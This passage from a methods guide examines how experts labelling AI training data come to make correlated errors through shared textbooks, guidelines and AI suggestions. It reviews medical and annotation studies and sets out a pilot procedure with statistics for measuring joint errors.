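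A belief held by a minority of a profession can still determine a panel's labels. Suppose a quarter of residents hold a false belief and mislabel every item it affects. If a project picks three residents at random, there is a 16% chance that at least two of them hold it. Such a panel will get all of those items wrong by majority vote.

The study also shows how a shared error could enter an answer key. Hoffman and colleagues decided which treatment was right by asking ten experienced physicians. Nine recommended a narcotic for the fracture and eight for the kidney stone, in line with World Health Organization guidelines. The key may well be correct, but a key based on professional agreement could not have revealed a mistake that most physicians share.

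### Shared guidelines: practices that trials overturned

Doctors sometimes agree for years on a treatment that a randomised trial later finds to be no better than doing less. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, call this a medical reversal. They found 396 reversals (13%) in 3,017 randomised trials from three leading journals. Among the 1,644 trials that tested established practices, the share was 24%. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in 1,542 trials from cancer journals between 2009 and 2018. Of those trials, 495 tested established practices, so the comparable share is 13%.

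Neither percentage is an estimate of how much of medicine is wrong, because researchers are more likely to run a trial of an established practice when they already doubt it. Later evidence also does not always settle whether a reversal was correct. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of the reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues list, were inconclusive on 28%, and did not exist for the rest.

Written guidelines had endorsed some of these practices. National stroke guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 stroke patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not, while adverse events occurred in 5% of those who wore them and 1% of those who did not. American and British colleges of obstetricians supported immediate delivery when a woman's waters break early but not before 34 weeks.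 A trial found no significant difference in newborn infections between immediate delivery and waiting, but babies whose mothers waited had less breathing difficulty.

If a project had asked three stroke specialists about stockings before that trial, they would probably have agreed, and a reward model would have learned to prefer answers recommending stockings. But Herrera-Perez and colleagues studied trials, not individual doctors' judgments. They also note that stockings became popular after a trial published in 2000. The guidelines and the doctors' habits may both have come from that earlier evidence, in which case specialists who had never read the guidelines would have given the same answer. There is therefore no clear evidence that the guidelines, although documented, caused specialists to agree.

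### Shared instructions: annotators who copied the examples

Experimenters can test instructions more directly by changing them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked at 14 datasets for testing language understanding, most of them consisting of questions written by crowd workers. Each dataset's instructions contained sample items. On average, 72.7% of the samples followed one dominant wording, such as "How long did...", as did about 60% of the items the workers wrote.

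That similarity could have arisen simply because some tasks call for certain wordings. So Parmar and colleagues asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, from instructions that either included or left out the samples.

| Dominant wording | Share of questions, with samples | Share of questions, without samples |
|---|---|---|
| "How long" | 68% | 38% |
| "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |

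The samples were a common cause here, though the experiment had only ten participants. It also concerned the wording of questions, none of which was wrong, so it didn't test whether samples can pull experts toward a wrong label. They might, for example, if the longer of two answers is marked as better in every sample in a guideline. Annotators may then conclude that they should favor longer answers.

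The habit carried over into models. One model trained only on questions with the dominant wording in DROP, a dataset of numerical questions about texts, scored 75.7 out of 100 on new questions with that wording and 31.8 on new questions without it. That was the widest gap among the seven datasets tested. On science questions, the gap was about one point.

### What a guideline gains and what it costs

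Experts without a guideline can still make correlated errors, because people with no clear rule to follow may fall back on habits they share. *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021) lists a lack of guidelines as a separate source of annotation bias, and recommends that experts in the field validate the instructions.

A possible example comes from *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026), which studied human labels on whether summaries are faithful to their source texts. Under the strict definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but the labels looked more like judgments of the summary's average quality. The clearest evidence came from summaries that humans had labeled faithful even though five language models all flagged the same sentence. Manual review found that between 50% and 89% of those sentences, depending on the dataset, were unsupported. Zhang and colleagues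 suspect that annotators rely on an overall impression when checking every sentence is too demanding. They didn't test that explanation, so the cause of the shared leniency isn't established.

A guideline also makes labels from different teams comparable. An invented panel of three experts illustrates the trade-off between improving each expert's accuracy and spreading the mistakes in a partly wrong guideline. Without a guideline, each expert is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A guideline raises each expert's accuracy to 90% but misleads all three on 5% of items. In the last row, experts who follow a worse guideline are wrong on 11% of items and right on the rest.

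| Panel of three | Each expert right | Majority right | All three agree | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 80% | 89.6% | 52% | 1 in 65 |
| Guideline wrong on 5% of items | 90% | 94.2% | 86% | 1 in 17 |
| Guideline wrong on 11% of items | 89% | 89.0% | 100% | 1 in 9 |

With the better guideline, the majority's error rate falls from 10.4% to 5.8%, so most projects would be right to adopt it. But 87% of the remaining errors are on items where the guideline is wrong, and unanimous verdicts are less reliable than before. With the worse guideline, every expert improves but the panel as a whole gets slightly worse. Agreement rises in both cases, so a project that judges its guideline by agreement would prefer the worse one.

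Precise rules also depend on the observations experts apply them to. Many fingerprint specialists favour a minimum of 12 matching features before declaring a match. The FBI had no such rule, but its examiner had charted 15 in the Mayfield case, which would have satisfied it. Only ten of these were real features of the finger that left the print. The FBI had apparently read the other five into a blurred print after seeing Mayfield's. One of the Inspector General's consultants argued that a 12-feature rule, properly applied, would have prevented the mistake. The Inspector General concluded that the examiners' errors would have led to a false match with or without such a rule, but still recommended more objective criteria so that first impressions would sway examiners less easily.

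Some sentences in a guideline define what the question means, such as whether a chatbot must say that it is not a professional. These can be unwise, but experts who follow them are answering the question that the project asked. Other sentences state facts, such as the maximum dose of a drug, and an error in one can mislead every expert who relies on it. A project should give each factual sentence a source and a date, and ask someone who did not write the guideline to check it. Mistakes in a guideline are easier to correct than mistakes learned at school, because once somebody finds one, the project can look up which version each expert used and relabel the affected items.

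### An inventory to fill in

The table below lists what to record about a panel. The last two columns give invented entries for the three paediatricians who compared answers about a child's dose.

| Possible common cause | Record for each expert | Example entry | Wrong label to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Where and when they trained, and which textbooks they still use | A and B learned from the old edition, C from the corrected one | A and B prefer the outdated dose |
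| Evidence | Documents, images and test results they see, and how the project selected the item | All three see the child's weight but no medical history | All three accept a dose that is unsafe with a kidney disease |
| Earlier conclusions | Any label they know of before giving their own | B sees A's label | B repeats A's mistakes on close calls |
| Guideline | Version and date, factual claims with sources, and every sample item | All three saw four samples that prefer the longer answer | All three prefer the longer answer when the doses are equal |
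| Tools | Calculators, reference sites and AI systems, with versions | A and C use the same dose calculator | A and C repeat its rounding error |

The last column takes the most thought and is the most useful. Any two specialists share hundreds of things, most of which don't affect the labels. An entry can wait until someone can name the items it would affect and the wrong label it would produce. The project can then test the entry by checking those items against known answers.

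If time is short, the evidence row is the best place to start, because cue correlation had the largest effect in the Broomell-Budescu model and an organiser can usually find out what the experts saw more easily than what they believe. The guideline row is also quick to fill in, since the project team wrote the document. Schooling takes longer, and a list of universities will not be enough, because graduates of the same university may have used different textbooks and graduates from different countries may have used the same one.

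The inventory of what the experts share should be complete before the labels arrive. Afterwards, it is too easy to find something in common between any two experts who made the same mistake.

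## Finding what experts share: AI assistance

Experts who use the same textbook or guideline still have to apply its rules themselves, whereas an AI system answers the specific item they are judging and often gives them all the same answer.

Experts can pick up an AI system's answers in several ways. The labelling tool may show a suggestion before the expert has decided. It may also fill in the label or write a rationale for the expert to confirm. Experts may consult a chatbot privately. They may also have learned the task from cases an AI system marked up, and still follow its patterns when they work without it.

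### How a shared suggestion affects a panel

The effect is easiest to calculate for numerical estimates. Suppose five radiologists measure the same tumour, and their own errors are independent with a variance of 1. An AI system's measurement also has an error variance of 1, independent of theirs. Each radiologist reports a weighted average, with weight $w$ on the AI's figure and $1-w$ on their own. The error in each report then has variance $w^2+(1-w)^2$. The $w^2$ part is the same in every report, so the error correlation between two radiologists is

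$$\frac{w^2}{w^2+(1-w)^2}.$$

Averaging the five reports shrinks only the private part, which leaves an error variance of $w^2+(1-w)^2/5$.

| Weight on the AI's figure | Error correlation | Error variance, one radiologist | Error variance, average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 1/6 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 4/5 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

A radiologist working alone is most accurate when they weight their own figure and the AI's equally, which halves the error variance. But if all five do this, their average is less accurate than it was without the AI. The panel's average is most accurate when each radiologist gives the AI's figure a weight of one sixth, which counts the AI as a sixth radiologist.

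This conflict weakens as the AI gets better. If the AI's error variance were a tenth of a radiologist's, equal weights would reduce the panel's error variance from 0.20 unaided to 0.075. Whether a suggestion helps or harms a panel therefore depends on how accurate the AI is and how far experts follow it when it is wrong.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and 12 of the suggestions on the last 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right on 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but on only 45.5% when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists also did much worse with wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the experiment alongside later work.

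Suppose three of the very experienced readers vote, we count each answer as right or wrong, and they decide independently once they have seen the suggestion. Their majority is right 92% of the time when the suggestion is right and 43% of the time when it is wrong. With a wrong suggestion, five readers would do slightly worse than three, at 42%, because under Condorcet's theorem adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time.

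Across all 40 mammograms, the same figures imply an error correlation of 0.14. An auditor could easily dismiss a correlation that low, even though the majority would be wrong more often than right on three in ten of the mammograms.

Dratsch and colleagues compared how readers did with right and wrong AI suggestions, but not how they did unaided, so the 37-point fall overstates the harm relative to having no AI. They also chose how often the suggestions were wrong. Sánchez notes that evidence of harm from AI assistance comes mostly from smaller or non-randomised studies, while large randomised trials have found benefits. In a Swedish screening trial, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

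It also isn't clear how much protection experience gives. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers | Without AI | With the AI's false mark |
|---|---|---|
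| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The very experienced readers were not swayed by the AI, unlike those in the mammography experiment. Each cell had only 30 ratings, so this is weak evidence that senior readers are immune to its influence. A panel organiser should not assume either that seniority solves the problem or that every specialist follows the AI.

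### Language-model advice to physicians

Later trials replaced marks on images with written advice from language models, which can give reasons. The results vary, and several trials found no significant effect. In one randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently made little use of advice that was better than their own judgement. People who mostly ignore a system gain little from it, but they are also unlikely to share its mistakes.

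The format of the advice seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. A single diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a ranked list of five raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

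When both the top diagnosis on the ranked list and its explanation were wrong, the radiologists gave that diagnosis 80.0% of the time, compared with 30.4% when the wrong advice came as step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists spot flaws, whereas a list of five diagnoses seemed complete and discouraged them from thinking of others.

Some of the difference between formats may come from the cases, because GPT-4 got different cases wrong in different formats and got only four of the 20 wrong with step-by-step reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three outputs were equally right or wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

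In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital to diagnose five cases each, first unaided, then after seeing ten diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and again after reading the model's reasoning. Seeing the list of diagnoses significantly improved the less experienced physicians' answers but not the specialists'. Reading the reasoning led to no further significant improvement in either group.

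Yu and colleagues also report that physicians were far less likely to improve when the list left out the correct diagnosis, and warn that such lists can mislead. But they counted unchanged answers together with worse ones. A list without the correct diagnosis can hardly help anyone find it, so this result mostly shows a lack of help and gives little idea of how often physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis.

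None of these comparisons shows how often physicians would have made the AI's mistake without seeing it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this directly. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only some. The physicians included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the suggestions and 62.3% of the time without them.

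When the assistant was wrong, physicians gave its diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. The difference could be due to chance ($P = 0.09$), and some of the authors work for the company that makes the assistant. Physicians who couldn't see the diagnosis presumably made the same mistake because the same symptoms misled both them and the assistant. An auditor who finds that experts repeated an AI's mistake therefore can't conclude that they copied it.

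The next table shows the results these rates would give for a panel of three physicians, assuming they decide independently after seeing the same advice.

| When the AI is wrong | One physician gives its diagnosis | At least two of three do | All three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cusacovich and colleagues, advice hidden | 38.8% | 33% | 6% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, advice shown | 55.8% | 59% | 17% |
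| Spitzer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% | 22% | 3% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, ranked list with a wrong explanation | 80.0% | 90% | 51% |

The figures in the last column are probably too low, because some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others and physicians will tend to choose the same ones.

AI-literacy training may not prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled physicians who had completed such training.

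### Pre-filled labels

Labelling tools can mark an answer in advance as well as suggest one. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers tagged excerpts from community conversations with themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" about vaccines. Five people tagged each excerpt. Some workers saw no suggestions, some saw a list of tags from GPT-4, with or without a note that it came from AI, and some saw GPT-4's tags already highlighted in the form.

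Without suggestions, 40% of the tags GPT-4 had chosen were applied by a majority of the five workers, and 8% by all five. With suggestions, the share applied by a majority was between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The share applied by all five was 38% when the tags were already highlighted. The people who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster.

These workers weren't experts, and the tags were matters of interpretation, so the experiment shows that people converged on the model's answers but not that those answers were wrong. Specialists might follow the model less. Still, workers used the tag for people who based vaccine decisions on data 4 times by themselves and 19 times when they saw GPT-4's list. Anyone studying why these communities accepted vaccines would have reached a different conclusion with the second set of tags than with the first.

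Pre-filled labels also distort later checks. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's tags against the workers' majority tags, using a measure on which 1 is a perfect match. The same GPT-4 tags scored 0.47 against unaided workers and 0.79 against workers who had seen its suggestions. If experts see a model's suggestions while preparing gold items, testing the model on those items will miss the mistakes that the experts accepted.

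A rise in agreement can be a good sign. In *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography* (2022), both junior and senior readers agreed more with their colleagues when they had AI support, and on average they also became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. A good system removes disagreements that come from readers' mistakes, but agreement would also have risen if the system had been wrong.

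### Learning from AI-marked cases

The most detailed evidence on shared errors comes from two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught 576 medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. All attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, before classifying 30 scans as benign or malignant. Tissue examined after surgery confirmed the 15 malignant cases, and three years without significant change confirmed the 15 benign ones.

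The AI system outlined the suspicious nodule, estimated the probability of cancer and listed seven measured features, such as volume. It was right on 25 of the 30 test scans. The first experiment randomly assigned 336 novices to four groups, which had AI during the workshop, the test, both or neither.

The second experiment used 240 new participants in three groups. One group never had AI. Another had it for the first 15 test scans and then lost it. In the workshop, the third saw a reduced version that showed only the outline and the probability. He and colleagues scored this experiment on the last 15 scans, which all participants read without AI.

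To measure shared errors, the researchers took each scan a novice misread and counted how many others in the group also misread it. The novices worked alone, so the researchers calculated how every possible committee of three within each group would have voted by majority. As a benchmark, they calculated how often the majority would have been right if the same three people had erred independently.

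In the table, the third column divides He and colleagues' count by the number of other people in the group.

| Group | One novice right | Others who misread the same scan | Majority of three right | Majority right if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | | |
| No AI | 67.8% | 57% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| AI in the workshop | 71.0% | 50% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| AI during the test | 75.5% | 31% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
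| AI in both | 81.3% | 26% | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| **Second experiment** | | | | |
| No AI | 77.8% | 40% | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| Reduced AI in the workshop | 82.4% | 37% | 86.1% | 91.9% |
| AI for the first 15 scans | 87.7% | 23% | 93.2% | 95.8% |

Even novices who never saw AI made many of the same mistakes as one another. In the first experiment, the average novice misread 32% of scans, but a novice who misread a scan shared that mistake with 57% of the group. The novices had all just attended the same lecture, and some scans were hard for everyone.

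In the first experiment, using AI during the test shrank the gap between the committees and the benchmark from 5.1 percentage points to 2.3. In the second, the gap shrank from 5.2 to 2.6 for novices who had used the AI on earlier scans but no longer had it. If novices had simply copied the system, one would expect the gap to widen.

A likely reason is that the AI was right on most of the scans that novices tended to misread together, so following it removed shared errors. Novices were also fairly good at rejecting its mistakes, and those who had AI only during the test overrode 67% of its wrong classifications. He and colleagues had warned them that the AI could be wrong and offered prizes to the best performers, which may have kept them alert. However, the AI misclassified only five test scans, so the experiment provides little evidence about a system that fails more often.

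AI in the workshop made both individuals and committees more accurate and slightly reduced the number of common errors. But the gap to the benchmark grew from 5.1 points to 6.4 in the first experiment and from 5.2 to 5.8 in the second. He and colleagues suggest that the AI-marked cases taught novices to approach scans in a uniform way, although they did not observe the novices' reasoning.

The two measures can move in different directions. The count falls when people make fewer mistakes, even if their mistakes are no more independent. In the first experiment, removing that effect gives a rough error correlation of 0.36 without AI, 0.29 with AI in the workshop and 0.09 with AI during the test. In the second, it is 0.23 without AI, 0.24 with the reduced workshop version and 0.12 with AI on the earlier scans. By this measure, AI in the workshop did not noticeably make errors more correlated.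 The majority still fell further behind the benchmark because the majority's accuracy also depends on how errors cluster in groups of three.

The widening is small enough to doubt. He and colleagues report that it is statistically significant, but their test compared 5,000 simulated sets of committees, all formed from the same few dozen people per group. That many simulations will make almost any difference look significant, and the test doesn't show whether other novices would give the same result.

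The practical result for someone running a panel is that AI cut common errors substantially when people used it on the task itself. When they used it only in training, the gains were smaller and independence may have fallen somewhat. But the participants were novices who had been taught for an hour and a half. Experts have less to learn from the system and have firmer habits, and He and colleagues caution that the effects on them may differ.

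Some evidence suggests that working with AI can also weaken experts' unaided skill. In a before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterward. Other changes over the same period may have contributed to the drop. If the effect is real, a panel whose members all rely on the same system could begin to overlook the same growths, even when they label without it.

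### Private use of a chatbot

An organiser can record what the labelling tool displays, but has much more difficulty knowing what experts have open in another window. A spokeswoman for Mercor has said that some contractors used AI for work they were supposed to do themselves. Yu and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, some physicians already use language models to help with diagnosis.

Researchers face the same difficulty. Some radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' unaided group said they had looked things up online, but none reported using a language model. Cusacovich and colleagues told their physicians, who worked from home, not to use outside diagnostic aids. Both studies relied on participants' honesty. If some people in the unaided groups did use a chatbot, the comparisons would understate its effect.

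Private use of AI can go unnoticed because it may improve the figures that organisers watch. In a hypothetical panel, three experts are each right 80% of the time when working alone, and their errors are independent. A chatbot is right on 90% of items, and anyone who consults it copies its answer. In the middle row, each expert independently consults it on a random half of the items.

| Use of the chatbot | Each expert right | All three agree | Majority right | Unanimous verdicts that are wrong |
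|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 52.0% | 89.6% | 1 in 65 |
| Half of the items | 85% | 68.5% | 91.0% | 1 in 30 |
| Every item | 90% | 100% | 90.0% | 1 in 10 |

When the chatbot is wrong, an expert who consults it half the time is wrong with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, so most panels make the chatbot's mistake. When it is right, the expert errs only 10% of the time. An organiser who scored these experts on gold items would see both accuracy and agreement rise. But a unanimous verdict would be wrong about twice as often as before, or more than six times as often if every expert always used the chatbot.

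The middle row is also the most accurate, because the experts and the chatbot sometimes correct each other's mistakes, so a blanket ban could make the labels worse. The organiser needs a record of who consulted which system on which item, and experts are more likely to disclose this if they don't lose their pay for doing so.

### Whether different AI products restore independence

If each of the three experts copied a different chatbot, and the chatbots erred independently, the majority would be right 97.2% of the time instead of 90%. Companies train their models separately, so spreading a panel's members across several products might help, but the full gain depends on the models erring independently.

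Schroeder and colleagues' results give a first reason for doubt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-4's tags scored 0.47 against unaided workers' tags and Llama's scored 0.44, but the two models' tags scored 0.62 against each other. The models could be more alike because both applied the guidelines better than the workers did, but their tags don't look independent.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The outcomes were already known, so Spiro could measure the models' errors. These correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. By the Clemen-Winkler formula, three forecasters with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. Spiro,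 who calls the three models a "single oracle with noise", puts the number at 1.3.

That conclusion is too strong because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. All three models are scored against the same outcome, so their errors are correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters who know nothing independently pick probabilities around 50%, with a variance of 0.04. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25, so the correlation between the forecasters' errors is $0.25/(0.25+0.04) = 0.86$. This is higher than the correlation between the models' errors, even though the two forecasters share no sources and haven't influenced each other.

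Calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove this effect, but Spiro reports only the overall figure. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared tendency, because all three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spreading a panel's members across the three products would not have avoided that bias. The models are no longer current, and their successors may resemble one another more or less than these did.

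Consulting several systems may create another problem, since people find agreement persuasive. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 crowd workers advice from one, three or five AI advisers on tasks such as predicting a person's income. People made more accurate decisions with a small group of advisers than with one, but larger groups brought no further gain. People relied too much on the advisers when they largely agreed, while a single dissenting adviser made people less inclined to conform. The advisers were simple statistical models with explanations by GPT-4o, so chatbots could have a different effect. But if several chatbots tend to make the same mistake, an expert who checks one against another may become more confident in that mistake.

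Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to people. The second of his three studies followed 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He compared the community's forecast on each question just before the launch with its forecast about three months later. The forecasts had moved toward the models' answers, but also toward the truth, which those answers partly reflected. After Spiro adjusted for the outcome, the community had moved 2.3% of the way toward the models, which was not distinguishable from zero.

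This null result is weak evidence that chatbots had no influence. If the true effect had been as large as the estimate, the study would have had only about a 23% chance of detecting it. The community forecast is a median, which barely moves if a minority copies a chatbot. The second reading also came only a few months after the launch, when few forecasters could have built chatbots into their work. Spiro used later models as stand-ins for the ones forecasters might have consulted. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

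The third study compared the topics on which people and models were biased. Before ChatGPT, the community's average errors across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' average errors, and both overestimated the chance of "yes" on technology questions by 25 percentage points. After ChatGPT, the correlation fell to −0.28, whereas it would have risen if people had been absorbing the models' biases. With only five topics and about 60 later questions, the change could easily be noise.

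Spiro attributes the earlier resemblance to models learning these biases from what people had written. The evidence is thin, but this explanation fits the case of the family physicians who made the same wrong diagnoses as the AI assistant without seeing its answers. An AI system that learned from a profession's writings may repeat that profession's mistakes. If it does, experts who consult it for a second opinion will get the same wrong answer they gave, and those who were unsure may stop doubting it.

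## Measuring whether experts err together

An inventory of what experts share identifies only possible causes of correlated errors. To find out which ones matter, a project can run a pilot in which all the experts label the same gold items and the organiser compares their mistakes.

### A pilot in six steps

1. Have every expert label every gold item separately, with the tools they will use in the real job.
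2. Make a table with a row for each item and a column for each expert. Enter whether the expert was right and, if not, which wrong answer they gave.
3. For each pair of experts, count the items that both got wrong. Then multiply their two error rates together and by the number of items, which gives the count to expect if they err independently.
4. Count the items that three or more experts got wrong.
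5. Repeat the counts for each true label, and for easy and hard items.
6. If the items have more than two possible answers, check how often two experts who both erred gave the same wrong answer.

In the trap example, where an outdated textbook misleads everyone on one item in ten, each expert gets about 40 of 200 gold items wrong. Two independent experts with that error rate would both err on $0.2 \times 0.2 \times 200 = 8$ items, whereas two experts misled by the textbook both err on about 22.

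Counting joint errors only between pairs of experts is not enough. In the earlier comparison of trap items with confusing items, each pair makes 22 joint errors per 200 items in both panels, but counting errors across all three experts shows a difference between the panels.

| Experts wrong, out of three | Independent errors | Trap items | Confusing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102 items | 126 items | 134 items |
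| One | 77 | 47 | 24 |
| Two | 19 | 6 | 30 |
| All three | 2 | 20 | 12 |

Because difficulty alone can make errors correlate, step 5 needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the panel, such as the size of a nodule or the error rate of a different group. If "hard" just means that the panel got the item wrong, sorting by difficulty removes the pattern the pilot is meant to detect.

Adjusting for difficulty can hide shared errors, even when difficulty is measured well. Someone who split the trap example into traps and ordinary items would find independent errors among the ordinary items and no variation among the traps, since everyone gets those wrong. The correlation would disappear, but the experts would still share the errors on the traps. It therefore helps to check the error rate in each group too. On two-choice items, a rate well above one half suggests that something is misleading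 the experts, not just that the items are difficult.

### Two measures of shared error

The error correlation condenses a pair's results into one number. Let $o$ be the share of items on which two experts are both right or both wrong, and let $c$ be the share expected if their errors were independent. If their error rates are $e_A$ and $e_B$, then

$$c = e_Ae_B + (1-e_A)(1-e_B), \qquad \text{error correlation} = \frac{o-c}{1-c}.$$

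This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, applied to whether each label is right or wrong instead of to the labels. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced it as "error consistency" to compare people with image-recognition models. In the trap example, $o = 0.822$ and $c = 0.68$, so kappa is 0.44, the same figure as before.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to picture an error correlation. If two experts are equally accurate, a correlation of 0.44 is what you would see if one copied the other's result on 44% of items and answered independently on the rest. The copying is only an illustration, since nobody in the trap example copies anyone else.

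The correlation between two experts' errors can mislead when the experts differ in accuracy. Suppose one errs on 10% of items and the other on 30%. Even if the weaker expert misses every item that the stronger one misses, the correlation is only 0.51. A low correlation therefore means little unless the error rates are reported with it. If one expert makes no mistakes in the pilot, the correlation is undefined, whatever the other does.

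The error correlation also ignores which wrong answer the experts gave. Four paediatricians might each give a different wrong dose because the question is hard. If they all give the dose from the old textbook, the textbook is probably the cause. *Agreement when both err* captures this difference by dividing the number of items on which two experts gave the same wrong answer by the number on which both were wrong.

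*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applies this measure to 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so if errors were random, two models that were both wrong would choose the same answer a third of the time. They did so 60% of the time on average. Two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A similar result for two experts on a panel would be a good reason to ask whether they had used the same chatbot.

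One third is too low a benchmark if one wrong answer is more tempting than the others. Suppose people who err pick the three wrong options 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Two of them choosing independently would pick the same one 46% of the time. An organiser can get a fairer benchmark from the wrong answers of people who don't share the suspected cause. The measure doesn't work for two-choice labels, including preference labels, because two experts who both err must give the same wrong answer. Asking experts why they made each choice recovers some of the information.

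### How many gold items a pilot needs

With 50 gold items, a pair in the trap example makes about 6 joint errors on average, compared with 2 for an independent pair, but the counts vary considerably between samples. A trap pair makes four or fewer joint errors a third of the time, and an independent pair makes four or more about one time in seven. With 200 items, the trap pair will usually make between 14 and 31 joint errors and the independent pair between 3 and 14, so the two are unlikely to be confused.

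Estimating the size of the correlation takes more items than detecting it. The ranges below are approximate 95% intervals for one pair in the trap example. The last column shows the results of putting each end of the range into the Clemen-Winkler formula for a panel of five.

| Gold items | Joint errors, trap pair | Joint errors, independent pair | Estimated error correlation | Effective number of experts |
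|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 2 | 0.14 to 0.75 | 1.2 to 3.2 |
| 200 | 22 | 8 | 0.29 to 0.60 | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 111 | 40 | 0.38 to 0.51 | 1.6 to 2.0 |

In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 items, and they suggest using at least 1,000. That many items would be expensive with specialists at 111 dollars an hour. For most panels, 200 is a sensible compromise, since the decision to investigate a common cause rarely depends on whether five experts are worth 1.5 or 2.3 independent opinions. Studies of readers' agreement often use fewer. *Development of a fully deep learning model to improve the reproducibility* (2025), a dental study, planned for 96 cases to estimate agreement between examiners' labels to within 0.2. With 96 gold items, the estimate of the error correlation in the trap example would be about as imprecise.

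Measuring whether experts err together takes enough errors to compare, and accurate experts make few. Two experts who are each right 95% of the time would average half a joint error per 200 items if they erred independently, so one or two joint errors could be bad luck or a sign of a serious problem. Klein and colleagues recommend tasks on which accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%. A project team can get closer to that by adding items of the kinds they suspect cause errors, as long as they reweight the results to the normal mix of items before reporting an overall figure.

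Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the error correlation in real data. A computer draws items at random from the pilot, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample, then recalculates the correlation. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep all the experts' answers to an item together, because separating them would destroy the dependence that the procedure is meant to measure.

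A suspicion recorded in the inventory beforehand is a better reason to single out a pair of experts than the fact that their correlation is the highest in the panel. A panel of five contains ten pairs, and even if all five experts are fully independent, the highest of the ten correlations across 50 items will typically be about 0.2 by chance.

### Gold labels written by similar experts

Everything so far assumes that the gold labels are correct. Most projects get them from senior members of the same profession, who may have learned from the same textbook as the panel and so may share its errors.

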